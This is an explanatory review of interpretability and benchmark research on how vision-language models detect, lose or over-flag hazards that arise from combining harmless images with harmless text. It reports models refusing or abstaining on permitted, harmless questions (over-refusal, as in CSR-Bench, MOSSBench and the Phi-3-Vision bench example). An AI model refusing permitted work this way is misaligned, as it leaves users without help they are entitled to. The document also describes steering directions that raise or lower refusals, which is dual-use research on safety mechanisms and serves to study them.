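The searches for safety neurons and attention heads used inputs in which the words, the picture or both were harmful. In many everyday dangers, the words and the picture are each harmless, and the danger comes only from their combination. For example, someone might photograph a red light at a pedestrian crossing and ask "Can I cross now?" A model trained to refuse harmful words would find none in this question, and the user needs a warning more than a refusal.

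### Benchmarks for combined hazards

*Safe Inputs but Unsafe Output* (2024) introduced SIUO, a benchmark of 167 cases written by people and 102 written with AI help. One case combines a view from a rooftop with text about exploring new worlds, which together suggest that the user may be thinking of jumping. Human judges found that 13 of 15 models responded safely less than half the time. The best, GPT-4V, did so about 53 percent of the time.

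Every case in SIUO is dangerous, so a model could score well by treating everything as dangerous. *Multimodal Situational Safety* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduced MSSBench, which pairs the same query with a safe scene and an unsafe one. For example, a question about how to practise running appears with an image of a clean walkway and with one of a cliff edge. On the benchmark's chat questions, GPT-4o responded appropriately to 98.8 percent of the safe scenes but only 19.8 percent of the unsafe ones. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged 64.0 percent over chat questions and household robot tasks, where guessing would score 50 percent.

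Newer models do better than those tested in 2024. *What Does a Safety Label Measure?* (Barrios and Barrios, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 labelled 88.4 percent of the chat cases correctly and GPT-6.1 Sol 74.2 percent. Part of the improvement may come from the form of the test, since the newer models were asked to label cases, while the 2024 scores came from ordinary answers. Zhou, Liu and colleagues had found that every model did better when asked directly whether something was safe.

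Picture size also partly predicts the benchmark's labels, because the safe pictures came from COCO and the unsafe ones, which tend to be larger, came from a web search. Barrios and Barrios showed that labeling pictures unsafe if they are longer than 640 pixels, and safe otherwise, is right 82.3 percent of the time, which beats or ties six of the seven commercial models they tested. The models probably don't use this rule. When the researchers put every picture on a canvas of the same size, the two small open models that were best at ranking the scenes by risk did almost as well as before. On 88 pairs chosen to remove the size cue, the rule's accuracy fell to 50 percent, while Claude Opus 5.5 scored 92.0 and GPT-6.1 Sol 71.0.

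Combined hazards are also unusually hard for models to detect in larger tests. In *VLSU*, Palaskar, Gatys and colleagues (2026) had people give each of 8,187 image-and-text pairs three labels, one for the image, one for the text and one for the two together. Models classified about 90 percent of cases correctly when image and text were both clearly unsafe, but only 20 to 55 percent when a safe image and safe text were unsafe together. In 34 percent of the errors on combined inputs, the model had classified both the image and the text correctly.

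Neither these scores nor a linear probe shows where in the network a hazard is lost. In *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations*, Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) built groups of four inputs by pairing a safe scene and a hazardous scene each with a request to describe something and a request to act. Only the request to act in the hazardous scene is unsafe. A rule that uses only the image or only the text can rank the unsafe input first in at most half of the groups, but a probe on the hidden states of Qwen3-VL-8B did so in 95.8 percent.

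That does not establish that the model had combined the two, because a probe reached 93.0 percent on image and text states that the model had computed separately and the researchers had joined end to end. A linear probe can do this by addition. If a hazardous scene adds 1 point and a request to act adds 1 point, the four inputs score 0, 1, 1 and 2, and the unsafe one scores highest even if the model has not related the scene to the request. Finding where a model relates them requires interventions.

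### Pairs that differ in one detail

Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues published such an intervention study in October 2026. Their benchmark, SSU-Bench, consists of pairs of nearly identical inputs, one safe and one unsafe. Earlier tracing studies often corrupted an input with random noise instead of using matched pairs. When the researchers applied noise to the visual tokens of unsafe images, the verdict changed to safe for only 28 of the 66 image pairs that their models had judged correctly.

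In each of the 57 text pairs, the picture is the same and the requests differ in one word. For example, one picture shows a railing at a cliff edge, and the user asks to stand either "behind" or "beyond" it. In each of the 60 image pairs, the request is the same and the pictures differ in one small region. This region covers a median of 2.65 percent of the picture, and every pixel outside it is identical. The difference might be a red traffic light, a crack in a bicycle helmet, or an oxygen tank beside a birthday cake whose candles the user wants lit. Two annotators checked that every picture and every request was harmless on its own.

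Each image pair also has a perception question, such as "Is the traffic light red?" The correct answer is "No" for the safe image and "Yes" for the unsafe one. If a model answers correctly but still calls the unsafe combination safe, misperception doesn't explain the error.

For the safety verdict, the model receives an instruction to answer "Yes" if the combination is safe and "No" if it is not. The researchers compare the scores ℓ that the model gives these two words as the next token:

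$$z = \ell_{\text{Yes}} - \ell_{\text{No}}, \qquad P_{\text{safe}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

A difference of 2 gives a probability of 0.88 for "safe". The results for the image pairs in the three main models were:

| Out of 60 image pairs | Qwen2.5-VL-32B | InternVL3-8B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both safety verdicts correct | 28 | 15 | 23 |
| Both perception answers correct | 51 | 48 | 48 |
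| Unsafe images called safe | 24 | 39 | 15 |
| Of these, changed detail seen | 19 | 30 | 12 |
| Safe images called unsafe | 8 | 8 | 22 |

Across the three models, 78 unsafe images passed as safe, and in 61 of these cases the model still answered the perception question correctly. In 54 of those 61 cases, the model also correctly answered "No" for the safe picture, so a habit of saying "Yes" can't explain the correct answers.

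However, a perception question directs the model to a particular detail. A model that confirms the oxygen tank is there when asked about it may not have detected the tank when asked to light the candles. The 61 cases show that the detail was available inside the model, but not that the model had detected it when judging safety. A correct answer also doesn't show that the model can work out why oxygen near a flame is dangerous.

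Some pairs also depend less on the combination of image and request than intended. Qwen2.5-VL judged 43 of the 57 text pairs correctly with the picture and still judged 23 correctly without it. Gemma called 23 of the 60 unsafe pictures unsafe when they came with no request. When Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues repeated their main analysis without the doubtful pairs, the locations they found moved by at most one layer.

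### Following the verdict through the layers

Activation patching works especially well on such pairs because the two inputs line up position by position. The researchers copied states from the safe input into the run on the unsafe one and measured the recovery, which is the share of the difference in verdict that the copied states carried over:

$$R = \frac{\tilde{P}^{u} - P^{u}}{P^{s} - P^{u}},$$

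where *P*ˢ and *P*ᵘ are the probabilities of "safe" for the safe and unsafe inputs, and *P̃*ᵘ is the probability for the unsafe input after patching. A recovery of 0 means that patching changed nothing, and 1 means that it raised the probability to its value for the safe input. The researchers patched only pairs that the model had judged correctly, since otherwise there is no difference in verdict to recover.

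In the early layers, the verdict depends on the changed detail. Copying the state of the changed word restored the safe verdict almost completely, as expected, since nothing else differs at the start. For image pairs, copying the visual tokens of the edited region gave an average recovery of 0.34 to 0.57, depending on the model, over the layers before the verdict comes to depend mainly on the final token. Copying the same number of visual tokens from elsewhere in the picture gave at most 0.02. Copying all the visual tokens gave 0.79 to 0.90, so the vision encoder had spread some of the evidence beyond the edited region.

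In the middle layers, the verdict depends on the text after the changed detail, which includes the rest of the request and the formatting markers before the answer. Copying the hidden states of this text gave a peak recovery of 0.52 to 0.79 for text pairs and 0.59 to 0.94 for image pairs. In the image pairs, the text is identical in both inputs, so its hidden states can differ only because attention has brought in information from the picture.

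Finally, the verdict reaches the final token. Copying this one state had almost no effect in earlier layers (0.01 to 0.03 on average) and then restored nearly the whole verdict (0.91 to 0.96). It has to work at the very last layer, because the model computes its answer from that state. The informative part is how suddenly the change comes and where. Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues define the handoff layer as the first layer at which copying the final token gives an average recovery above 0.5:

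| Handoff layer | Qwen2.5-VL-32B | InternVL3-8B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text pairs | 45 | 19 | 26 |
| Image pairs | 44 | 18 | 26 |
| Perception questions | 44 | 20 | 26 |
| MSSBench pairs | 44 | 18 | 25 |
| Layers in the model | 64 | 28 | 48 |

A changed word and a changed patch of picture therefore reach the final token at nearly the same depth. Individual pairs varied little, with 153 of the 160 crossing 0.5 within one layer of the average. The third row shows that the route isn't specific to safety, since an answer about the colour of a traffic light takes the same path as a verdict about crossing the road.

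To find the connections that move the verdict, the researchers used attention knockout, which stops one group of positions from attending to another. *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2024) had applied the method to ordinary questions about pictures, and found information flowing from the image to the question and then to the answer. In the safety study, the measure is how much of the original difference in *z* between the safe and unsafe inputs remains:

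$$\frac{\tilde{z}^{s} - \tilde{z}^{u}}{z^{s} - z^{u}}.$$

If blocking a connection reduces the difference from 8 to 2, 25 percent remains. The researchers blocked each connection in about an eighth of the layers at a time. The ranges below cover the three models at the layers where blocking mattered. For image pairs, "changed detail" means all the visual tokens.

| Blocked connection | Difference remaining, text pairs | Difference remaining, image pairs |
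|---|---|---|
| Final token to changed detail | at least 92% | at least 92% |
| Later text to changed detail | 55–70% | 24–56% |
| Final token to later text | 18–51% | 32–73% |

The first row shows that, for the image pairs, at least 92 percent of the difference remained even when the final token could not attend to the picture in any layer. The model therefore gets its safety verdict about a picture almost entirely through the words that follow the picture. The direct connection can still serve as a partial backup, because in text pairs, blocking both it and the connection to the later text left only 12 to 20 percent of the difference.

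A few attention heads carry out much of the last step. Blocking the 20 most influential heads removed 33 to 59 percent of the difference in pairs not used to choose them, compared with 2 to 9 percent for 20 random heads. Between 12 and 16 of the 20 were the same for text and image pairs.

### One direction for words and pictures

Once the verdict has reached the final token, a single direction largely controls it. Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues computed this direction as a difference of means. For pair *i*, they averaged over all the other correctly judged pairs *j*, so that the pair under test never contributed:

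$$\Delta_{-i} = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i}\big(\mathbf{a}_j^{s} - \mathbf{a}_j^{u}\big),$$

where **a** is the final token's hidden state for the safe (*s*) or unsafe (*u*) input. Adding this vector at about the handoff layer turned unsafe verdicts into safe ones as effectively as copying the state from the pair's own safe input. Random vectors of the same length recovered at most 5 percent of the difference.

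A direction computed from image pairs alone also changed the verdicts on text pairs, and vice versa. At the handoff layer, the two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.92 in all three models, about as high as the similarity between directions computed from two halves of the same set. This is compatible with the evidence that refusals of harmful pictures may depend on many directions, because recognising hazards could involve many directions even if the result is represented along one.

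At the handoff layer, the shared direction seems to represent the safety verdict rather than the answer word. The original prompts couldn't distinguish the two, since every safe input led to "Yes" and every unsafe input to "No". The researchers therefore reversed the instruction, so that "Yes" meant unsafe, and added the original direction at that layer. If it stood for the word "Yes", it should have made the model call the input unsafe. Instead, it moved the verdict towards safe, now expressed as "No", in all 65 pairs tested in Qwen2.5-VL and 45 of 47 in Gemma. A few layers later, the same vector did push towards "Yes", so the model seems to settle the verdict first and choose the word afterwards. InternVL3 mostly failed to follow the reversed instruction, so the researchers couldn't run this test on it.

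Other evidence supports the same conclusion but is weaker. The verdict direction was nearly at right angles to the direction the output layer uses to separate "Yes" from "No", with a cosine of 0.01 to 0.06. But the cosine was only 0.05 to 0.22 even at the last layer, where the state has to determine the output word, so a low cosine is weak evidence that the two directions differ in meaning. Removing the verdict direction in the five layers around the handoff left at most 28 percent of the difference between safe and unsafe inputs, while removing the output direction left at least 98 percent.

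The direction also probably reflects the answer word, not just the safety judgment. Under the reversed instruction, its effect was only 28 to 58 percent as large as before. In Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3, its cosine with the direction for perception answers was −0.40 and −0.46, respectively. The safe picture gets a "Yes" for safety and a "No" for perception, so some trace of the answer word would make the cosine negative. If the direction reflected only the answer word, the cosine should be much closer to −1.

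### Where the missed hazards disappear

After mapping the normal route, the researchers examined 59 missed hazards to find where it failed. In each case, the model had called both pictures of a pair safe but had correctly answered the perception question about the unsafe one. At each position, they computed a hazard direction from the correctly judged pairs and measured how far the unsafe picture moved the hidden state along it. The values below are relative to the average shift in the correctly judged pairs.

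| Shift in the missed hazards | Qwen2.5-VL-32B | InternVL3-8B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited region of the picture | 79% | 63% | 70% |
| Text after the picture, safety question | 9% | 20% | 16% |
| Text after the picture, perception question | 85% | 77% | 75% |

The first row shows less of a loss than it seems to, because the visual tokens registered the missed hazards about as well as the others. Scored in the same way, with each pair left out of its own average, the correctly judged pairs reached only 55 to 62 percent in the edited region. In the text after the image, the correctly judged pairs reached about 90 percent and the missed hazards only 9 to 20 percent, so the missed hazards were lost between the image and the text.

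When the question was about the detail itself, the same pictures moved the text 75 to 85 percent as far as in the correctly judged pairs. The connection can evidently carry the information, but asking the model to judge safety didn't make it retrieve that information. This result doesn't fit neatly on either side of the dispute over recognition and refusal, because the model has the relevant fact but hasn't turned it into a judgement of danger.

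A small shift at the final token would prove much less, because these are by definition cases where the model gave the safe and unsafe pictures the same verdict. Information about the hazard could have reached the text tokens and been lost before the final token.

Attention measurements are consistent with this account. In the layers where text tokens normally draw information from the picture, they attended less to the edited region when the model missed the hazard than when it judged the pair correctly. In Qwen2.5-VL, the region received attention in proportion to its size in the correct cases and about half as much in the missed ones. The missed regions were no smaller and no further from the centre of the picture than the correctly judged ones. In Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3, the text tokens also attended less to the same region of the safe picture, which contained no hazard. Where the model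 attends seems to depend on the scene and the request, so it can easily miss a hazard in an unexpected place.

This might also explain an older result. Zhou, Liu and colleagues found that open models judged the chat cases in MSSBench better after captioning the picture. The captions sometimes mentioned a crucial detail that the models had ignored when judging directly. A caption puts the detail into the text, where it would otherwise be missing, but this only helps if the caption mentions the right detail. In the household robot tasks, captions made the judgements worse because they contained too much irrelevant detail.

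### Redirecting attention

If the model misses hazards because its text tokens attend too little to the relevant part of the image, increasing that attention should recover some of them. Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues first tested this with the edited region marked in advance. Multiplying the attention weights from the text to that region by 16 recovered 19 of the 59 missed hazards, while boosting the same number of random tokens recovered 10.

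No user marks the hazard in a photograph, so a practical repair has to find the relevant tokens itself. For each visual token *v*, the researchers computed how far it would push the text along the hazard direction **d** if the attention heads looked at nothing else:

$$s_v = \sum_{h} \big(W_O^{h} W_V^{h}\, \mathbf{x}_{h,v}\big) \cdot \mathbf{d}_h.$$

The vector **x** is the token's state as it enters attention in layer *h*, and the two matrices convert it into what attention would add at the receiving position. The repair selects the 10% of visual tokens with the highest scores and multiplies the text's attention weights on them by 32, from the first layer to about the handoff.

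That is a strong intervention. If the chosen tokens would normally receive 5 percent of the attention, multiplying their weight by 32 gives 1.6 against 0.95 for everything else. After rescaling, they receive 1.6/2.55, or about 63 percent.

The researchers chose the settings on half of the image pairs and tested them on the other half, then swapped the halves. They tuned three alternatives in the same way and also boosted random tokens. The totals for the three models were:

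| Repair | Missed hazards recovered (of 59) | Pairs judged correctly (of 180) |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 66 |
| Boost the selected visual tokens | 32 | 93 |
| Require a higher score to call an input safe | 18 | 78 |
| Steer the final token towards "unsafe" | 14 | 66 |
| Boost random visual tokens (average) | 14 | 74 |
| Boost all visual tokens | 12 | 77 |

The stricter threshold is the most important comparison, because any method that makes a model flag more inputs will catch some hazards. On 142 safe pictures, the threshold produced 12 new false alarms and the attention repair produced 15, but the repair recovered 14 more hazards than the threshold did. Applying the same boost only in later layers recovered one hazard, which supports the claim that hazards are lost before those layers.

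The hazard directions used for the 32 recoveries drew on pairs from both halves, which could have helped the repair. With directions drawn only from the other half, recoveries rose to 37, so leakage between the halves doesn't explain the success.

With no further tuning, the number of MSSBench pairs judged correctly, out of 600, rose from 107 to 137 in Qwen2.5-VL, from 72 to 187 in InternVL3 and from 191 to 290 in Gemma. The number of safe pictures wrongly judged unsafe rose more in Gemma, from 60 to 95, than in Qwen2.5-VL, from 5 to 12.

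Even with the repair, the models judged only about half of the image pairs in SSU-Bench correctly and missed 27 of the 59 hazards. For some of the missed hazards, the boost may have targeted the wrong tokens. For others, the model may have processed the detail without linking it to danger, which no change in attention would fix.

### From yes/no verdicts to ordinary answers

The study uses few examples. SSU-Bench has 117 pairs, and the patching results for image pairs in InternVL3 come from 15 of them. The pictures in the image pairs are AI-generated. "Unsafe" also covers cases as different as drinking cleaning fluid and sending a traveller to extra security screening because of a turban, and the models may not process these as one kind of judgement.

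Several checks make it less likely that the three stages are an accident of the sample. The researchers wrote 46 more text pairs after finalizing all their analyses, and the handoff shifted by at most one layer on these pairs. Smaller models in the Qwen2.5-VL and Gemma-3 families had the handoff at a similar relative depth. Two newer models, Gemma-4-26B and Meta's Muse-Glimmer-30B, showed the same stages. They had detected the changed detail in 47 of the 56 unsafe images that they classified as safe.

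The forced choice between "Yes" and "No" is a more serious limit, because people rarely ask a model for a safety verdict. In a smaller test, Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues let the models answer requests normally while steering them towards "unsafe". The share of answers that warned of a risk rose from 42–53 percent to 60–82 percent, compared with 46–48 percent when the models were steered with a random vector. For a photograph with a visible identity card, Qwen2.5-VL went from praising the picture as a cover image to warning about privacy. The direction therefore affects ordinary answers too, but the count included answers about safe pictures, so some of the new warnings may have been needless.

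Barrios and Barrios found a wide gap between how small models rate the risk in a scene and how they answer ordinary requests about it. They asked two models for camera settings for photographing moving trains, once with a picture taken from above a rail yard and once with a picture taken on the track. Both models gave the track a higher probability of being unsafe, but both answered with shutter speeds and didn't mention the danger. Over 150 pairs of scenes, the two models ranked the unsafe scene as riskier about 92 percent of the time. In their ordinary answers, however, one model gave warnings for about 55 percent of the unsafe scenes and 45 percent of the safe ones, and the other for about a quarter of each.

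Conversely, a model that is quick to label danger may still assist with it. When Palaskar and colleagues asked GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking to classify examples from MSTS, an earlier benchmark by Röttger, Attanasio and colleagues (2025), it called 99.5 percent of them unsafe. Li and colleagues found that the same model refused only about a tenth of neutral queries for help with the activity shown in a harmful scene. The two studies used different pictures, so the comparison is loose.

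Tracing and repair both need access to hidden states and attention weights, so outsiders can run them on open models such as Gemma, but not on Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6.1 Sol. Only the developers of those two can currently test whether the hazards these models still miss are lost at the same point.

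## Can safety training hide what the model has seen?

A model can also decline a harmless question that the picture answers. Suppose someone uploads a photograph of a park and asks what colour the bench is, and the model says it can't help. The refusal alone doesn't show whether the model failed to make out the bench or had the colour available and declined anyway.

### One question under two instructions

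Gupta and Chakraborty (2026), in *When Safety Overrides Vision*, gave three VLMs the same images and questions under two different instructions. The default instruction asked for a concise answer based on the picture. The other described the model as a "safe and cautious" assistant and told it to abstain unless the evidence was clearly visible. They used 2,000 image-question pairs from each of three benchmarks: VQAv2 (everyday questions about photographs), GQA (objects and how they relate) and POPE (whether a given object is present).

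Under the default instruction, Qwen3-VL-8B and LLaVA-1.6-7B never abstained, and Phi-3-Vision abstained on 4–7 percent of questions. Under the cautious instruction, the rates rose to 28–56 percent for Qwen3-VL, 36–44 percent for Phi-3-Vision and 3–13 percent for LLaVA.

Gupta and Chakraborty call the second instruction "safety-constrained", but it doesn't mention harm. It prohibits unsupported claims, so the model is following the instruction when it abstains on a question it would have got wrong. The experiment also changes only the instruction, so it provides only indirect evidence about safety training.

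The abstention counts are rough too, because they rely on stock phrases such as "not visible". Asked whether a picture contained a car, Qwen3-VL answered "No" by default and "Not visible" under the cautious instruction, which means much the same thing. Other examples are clearer. Phi-3-Vision correctly found a bench in one picture and called it brown, but under the cautious instruction it apologised and said it couldn't assist with that. The instruction had supplied a sentence for abstaining, about being unable to determine the answer, but Phi-3-Vision used the wording of a safety refusal instead.

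### Does the visual evidence survive?

The vision encoder doesn't receive the instruction, so the same picture produces the same visual tokens both times. Any loss has to happen in the backbone. To look for it, Gupta and Chakraborty blurred each picture heavily and measured how much the score of the answer's first word changed at every layer:

$$V_l = z_l^{\text{clean}} - z_l^{\text{blurred}}.$$

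If a word scores 12 with the clean picture and 9 with the blurred one, the picture's influence on that word is 3. This influence persisted through the layers both when models answered and when they abstained, and Gupta and Chakraborty conclude that abstaining models can still see the answer.

When a model abstains, the first word is something like "Not" or "Sorry", so *V* shows only that the picture affected the abstention, not that "brown" was still represented anywhere. The picture's influence also weakened in the deeper layers when Qwen3-VL and LLaVA abstained. A more direct test would track the score of the default answer while the model abstains, much as Veikherman and colleagues ranked the correct colour against its competitors.

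The intervention is better evidence. Gupta and Chakraborty computed a difference of means between abstentions and answers at the first generated token, then subtracted it from the hidden state while the cautious instruction stayed in place. The results for two of the models, in percent of questions, were:

| Model and benchmark | Correct, before → after | Abstained, before → after | Wrong, before → after |
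|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, VQAv2 | 63 → 81 | 32 → 9 | 5 → 10 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, GQA | 53 → 63 | 28 → 5 | 19 → 32 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, POPE | 41 → 68 | 56 → 1 | 3 → 33 |
| Phi-3-Vision, VQAv2 | 34 → 39 | 44 → 33 | 22 → 28 |
| Phi-3-Vision, GQA | 33 → 45 | 40 → 30 | 27 → 25 |
| Phi-3-Vision, POPE | 55 → 85 | 36 → 10 | 9 → 5 |

Phi-3-Vision's result on POPE is the most convincing. Correct answers rose by 30 points and wrong ones fell, so the model evidently had the information for most of the questions it had declined. Qwen3-VL on VQAv2 also gained far more correct answers than wrong ones.

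On POPE, by contrast, Qwen3-VL's correct answers rose by 27 points and its wrong answers by 30, about what guessing would produce on yes-or-no questions. (The published figures after the intervention add up to 102 percent, probably because of rounding.) On GQA, wrong answers also rose more than correct ones. The model may have been right to abstain on some of these questions. Alternatively, subtracting a direction computed largely from replies that begin with "Not" could push the model away from negative answers in general, including correct ones.

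Adding the direction instead of subtracting it raised Qwen3-VL's abstentions on VQAv2 from 32 to 45 percent, and changes in later layers had larger effects than changes in early ones. Gupta and Chakraborty did not compare their direction with a random one, so the experiment can't show how much of the effect any change of the same size would have produced.

They also found that models were about as confident in their next word when abstaining as when answering, and argue that uncertainty alone doesn't explain the abstentions. But confidence in the next word doesn't rule out uncertainty about the image. A model could be very uncertain about the bench's colour and still assign a high probability to starting its reply with "Sorry".

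### "I cannot see enough" and "I should not help"

In *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*, Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026) studied 900 questions about 176 images. None of the questions can be answered from its image, so the right response is to decline. Some rest on a false premise, for example, and others depend on context outside the frame. A judge model sorted each response into an attempted answer, a refusal that cites missing evidence, a refusal that cites safety, or a refusal with no clear reason. It separately flagged responses that both refused and tried to answer.

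The researchers added one of three instructions. The first told the model to refuse if the picture held too little evidence. The second told it to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones normally, which should have made no difference because all the questions were harmless. The third told it to refuse whatever "should not be answered", without giving a criterion. With the instruction placed before the question, the refusal rates in percent were:

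| Model | No instruction | Missing evidence | Harmful requests | No criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-2B | 13.9 | 40.9 | 27.1 | 55.3 |
| InternVL3-8B | 26.6 | 65.4 | 32.9 | 57.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 34.7 | 65.0 | 33.1 | 56.2 |

The instruction about harm had little effect on Qwen2.5-VL but nearly doubled the refusals of InternVL3-2B, from 125 to 244. The model cited safety in only 12 of the 244. In the others it cited missing evidence or gave no clear reason, although the only change was a sentence about dangerous requests. A model's stated reason is therefore poor evidence of why it refused, and the taxonomy separates the two kinds of refusal only by their wording.

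Individual responses were also much less stable than the averages indicate. Between 14 and 24 percent of them changed from answer to refusal, or from refusal to answer, when an instruction came after the question instead of before it. Placing the instruction about missing evidence after the question lowered the refusal rate in both InternVL3 models but raised it by 15 percentage points in Qwen2.5-VL.

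Post-training had larger effects. The researchers trained each model on 10,000 examples using four methods. Models trained with supervised examples or a preference method called ORPO refused 84 to 95 percent of the test questions without any instruction. Another preference method, SimPO, changed refusal rates by only 1 to 6 percentage points. The heavily trained models often contradicted themselves, and up to a third of the responses from one of them combined a refusal with an attempted answer.

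None of the trained models refused to describe any of the 176 images, and their accuracy on MMMU showed no clear change. This makes blanket refusal unlikely, but describing a picture is about the easiest test to pass. As Suresh and colleagues acknowledge, the study has no matched questions that can be answered from the picture. It therefore doesn't show whether a model trained this way would also decline to name the colour of a visible bench.

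The internal intervention used a direction computed for each model as the difference of means between questions it had refused and questions it had answered without instructions. Adding this direction at one layer raised refusals by 1 to 15 points across 21 combinations of model and instruction, and the increase was statistically clear in 20 of them.

Two controls narrow down the explanation. A random direction of the same length did not increase refusals, so the size of the push alone doesn't explain the effect. The researchers also recomputed the direction after shuffling the "answered" and "refused" labels within each category of question. This direction didn't increase refusals either, which rules out the mix of question types and the averaging procedure as causes. The real direction increased refusals by 5 to 12 points more than the controls did. The researchers ran the controls under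 two of the seven instruction conditions, with one version of each control per model.

Neither control rules out a general reluctance to answer. Of the new refusals, 43 to 82 percent cited missing evidence, and most of the others gave no clear reason. The direction seems to favour refusals that say "I cannot see enough", but it does not seem specific to them.

### Over-refusal on harmless image requests

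An early benchmark for this problem, *MOSSBench* (2024), contains 300 harmless image-text pairs that tend to trigger refusals. *Steering Multimodal Large Language Models Decoding for Context-Aware Safety* (2025) lists the benchmark's three categories as exaggerated risk, negated harm and counterintuitive interpretation. In *VSCBench*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) tested both kinds of error with 3,600 image-text pairs that look or read alike but differ in safety. Some of the repairs they tried made models better calibrated but less useful in general.

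*CSR-Bench* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) includes 296 harmless requests whose wording sounds alarming but whose pictures should show they are innocent, such as a question about killing an enemy in a video game. Gemini 3 Pro responded normally to 93.4 percent of them and Qwen3-VL-8B to only 63.1 percent. Qwen3-VL-8B also had the highest score of the 16 models on the benchmark's safety cases, 70.3 percent. Its reasoning version answered more of the harmless requests (86.9 percent) but scored lower on safety (58.9 percent). The trade-off between safety and answering harmless requests varies by model, since Gemini 3 Pro scored 66.6 percent on safety while refusing very few of the harmless requests.

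Liu, Shi and colleagues also rewrote each request as text alone, describing the picture in words. All 13 models compared in this way answered more of the harmless requests when they were written as text, by 1 to 20 points. Li and colleagues had found that attaching a photograph to harmless text increases refusals. Here the picture contained the information that should have prevented the refusal, but the models used it less well than a written version.

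A refusal can be good evidence that a model recognized harmful content if the test also includes similar harmless content. *DUAL-Bench* (Ren, Nakov and Naseem, 2025) asked 18 models to describe pictures of printed instructions, some harmful and some altered to be harmless. GPT-4.1 refused 70.4 percent of the harmful ones and 0.6 percent of the harmless ones. The two sets had the same layout, so its refusals must have depended on reading the words. GPT-5 refused only 2.8 percent of the harmful ones, but it was describing them, so the lower rate doesn't mean that it read them less well. Ren and colleagues wanted a description with a warning, which the best model gave 12.9 percent of the time.

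Without such a comparison, we can infer much less from a refusal. *EviSafe* (Li and Liu, 2026) tested eleven models on 1,181 scenarios, first with an ordinary request and then with a separate prompt asking which evidence in the text and image determined the safe response. When the models handled the ordinary request correctly, they also reported the right evidence in 24.7 percent of cases. That figure covers answers to safe requests as well as refusals and warnings, and a model may fail to report evidence that it used. In 16.2 percent of all cases, the models mostly identified the evidence but still handled the ordinary request wrongly.

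Editing the hazard out of a scenario tests the model without relying on its explanations. Claude Opus 4.6 warned or refused in 77.9 percent of the unsafe originals that had a safe edited version. In about a quarter of those cases, it still did so after the edit. Some edited pictures may have kept traces of the hazard, but in other cases something else in the scene probably triggered the caution. Li and Liu's judge classed 29.6 percent of this model's responses as over-refusals, compared with 7.9 percent across all eleven models. Claude Opus 4.6 also complied least often with unsafe requests.

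### Safety refusal or general caution

*A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* offers a way to tell better recognition of harm from a general change in caution. The study gave 17 open models, some with reasoning both on and off, 655 harmful requests and 1,319 harmless ones that sound risky. If *H* is the share of harmful requests refused and *F* the share of harmless ones, signal detection theory defines

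$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big(z(H) + z(F)\big),$$

where *z* converts a share into a position on the normal curve. The separation *d′* measures how well refusals distinguish the two kinds of request. The threshold *c* measures how readily the model refuses anything, and a lower value means more refusals. The refusal rates for some of the models, in percent, were:

| Model | Harmless, text only | Harmless, blank image | Harmful, text only | Harmful, blank image |
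|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 40.0 | 74.1 | 90.1 | 96.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 50.3 | 77.6 | 96.9 | 98.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 4.5 | 15.6 | 76.9 | 92.5 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, reasoning | 40.9 | 45.3 | 92.7 | 91.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 50.8 | 27.8 | 97.5 | 93.4 |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash, reasoning | 12.9 | 2.4 | 77.1 | 60.7 |

For Qwen3-VL-2B, the blank image lowered the threshold from −0.52 to −1.25, while the separation fell from about 1.5 to 1.2. The model refused more harmful requests because it refused more requests of every kind. Of the 22 combinations of model and reasoning mode, 10 became stricter with the image and 7 became looser. In the 14 combinations where refusals changed clearly for both sets of requests, they rose or fell together.

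The study presents this as refuting Li and colleagues' conclusion that refusal depends mainly on the text. Much of the conflict is probably due to how Li and colleagues filtered their requests, which left little room for an image to add refusals.

In Qwen3-VL-8B, part of this change passes through the final token's hidden state at a single layer. Adding the average image-induced shift to that state raised refusals of 100 harmless text requests from 44 to 65, while adding a random direction resulted in 39. Subtracting the shift when the image was present lowered refusals from 81 to 64. The researchers couldn't usefully repeat this test with harmful requests, because the model refused 97 of 100 with or without the image.

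None of these interventions has been shown to isolate safety refusal. Gupta and Chakraborty recovered answers to harmless questions but did not check whether the same subtraction would make a model answer dangerous ones. Suresh and colleagues did not test their direction on harmful requests either. Abstention and safety refusal may be partly separate mechanisms, since Joad and colleagues found that text models without their safety direction still declined many vague or incomplete requests. Testing the abstention and safety directions on both unanswerable and harmful requests in the same VLM would show how far they overlap.

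## What can an auditor conclude from tests and internal signals?

An auditor can test a model's answers, read its hidden states, or change those states and see whether the answers change. Testing requires only the ability to send requests, but the other two methods require access to the model's internals. This deeper access doesn't guarantee a firmer conclusion, because each method can produce a misleadingly good result in its own way.

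### Benchmarks whose text gives away the picture

*VLSBench* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a flaw in many safety benchmarks that use images. The text of a request reveals the danger in the picture, a problem the paper calls visual leakage. For example, one picture shows gambling and the text mentions an "online gambling site". A model can correctly refuse this request without using the picture.

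Leakage can greatly raise a score. Suppose a benchmark has 100 dangerous requests, and the danger is clear from the text in 90 of them. The other 10 test whether the model uses images, because their danger is visible only in the picture. A model that refuses 95 percent of the 90 but only one of the 10 still scores 86.5 percent.

Hu and colleagues looked for leakage by having a safety classifier judge the requests in four benchmarks with and without their pictures. In SafeBench, the set of requests behind FigStep, the classifier judged 54.8 percent of the requests harmful with their pictures, and it judged almost all of the same requests (54.4 percent of the total) harmful from the text alone. The difference was less than one percentage point in every benchmark. This check alone is weak evidence of leakage, because a classifier that mostly ignores pictures would show a similarly small difference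 on any benchmark.

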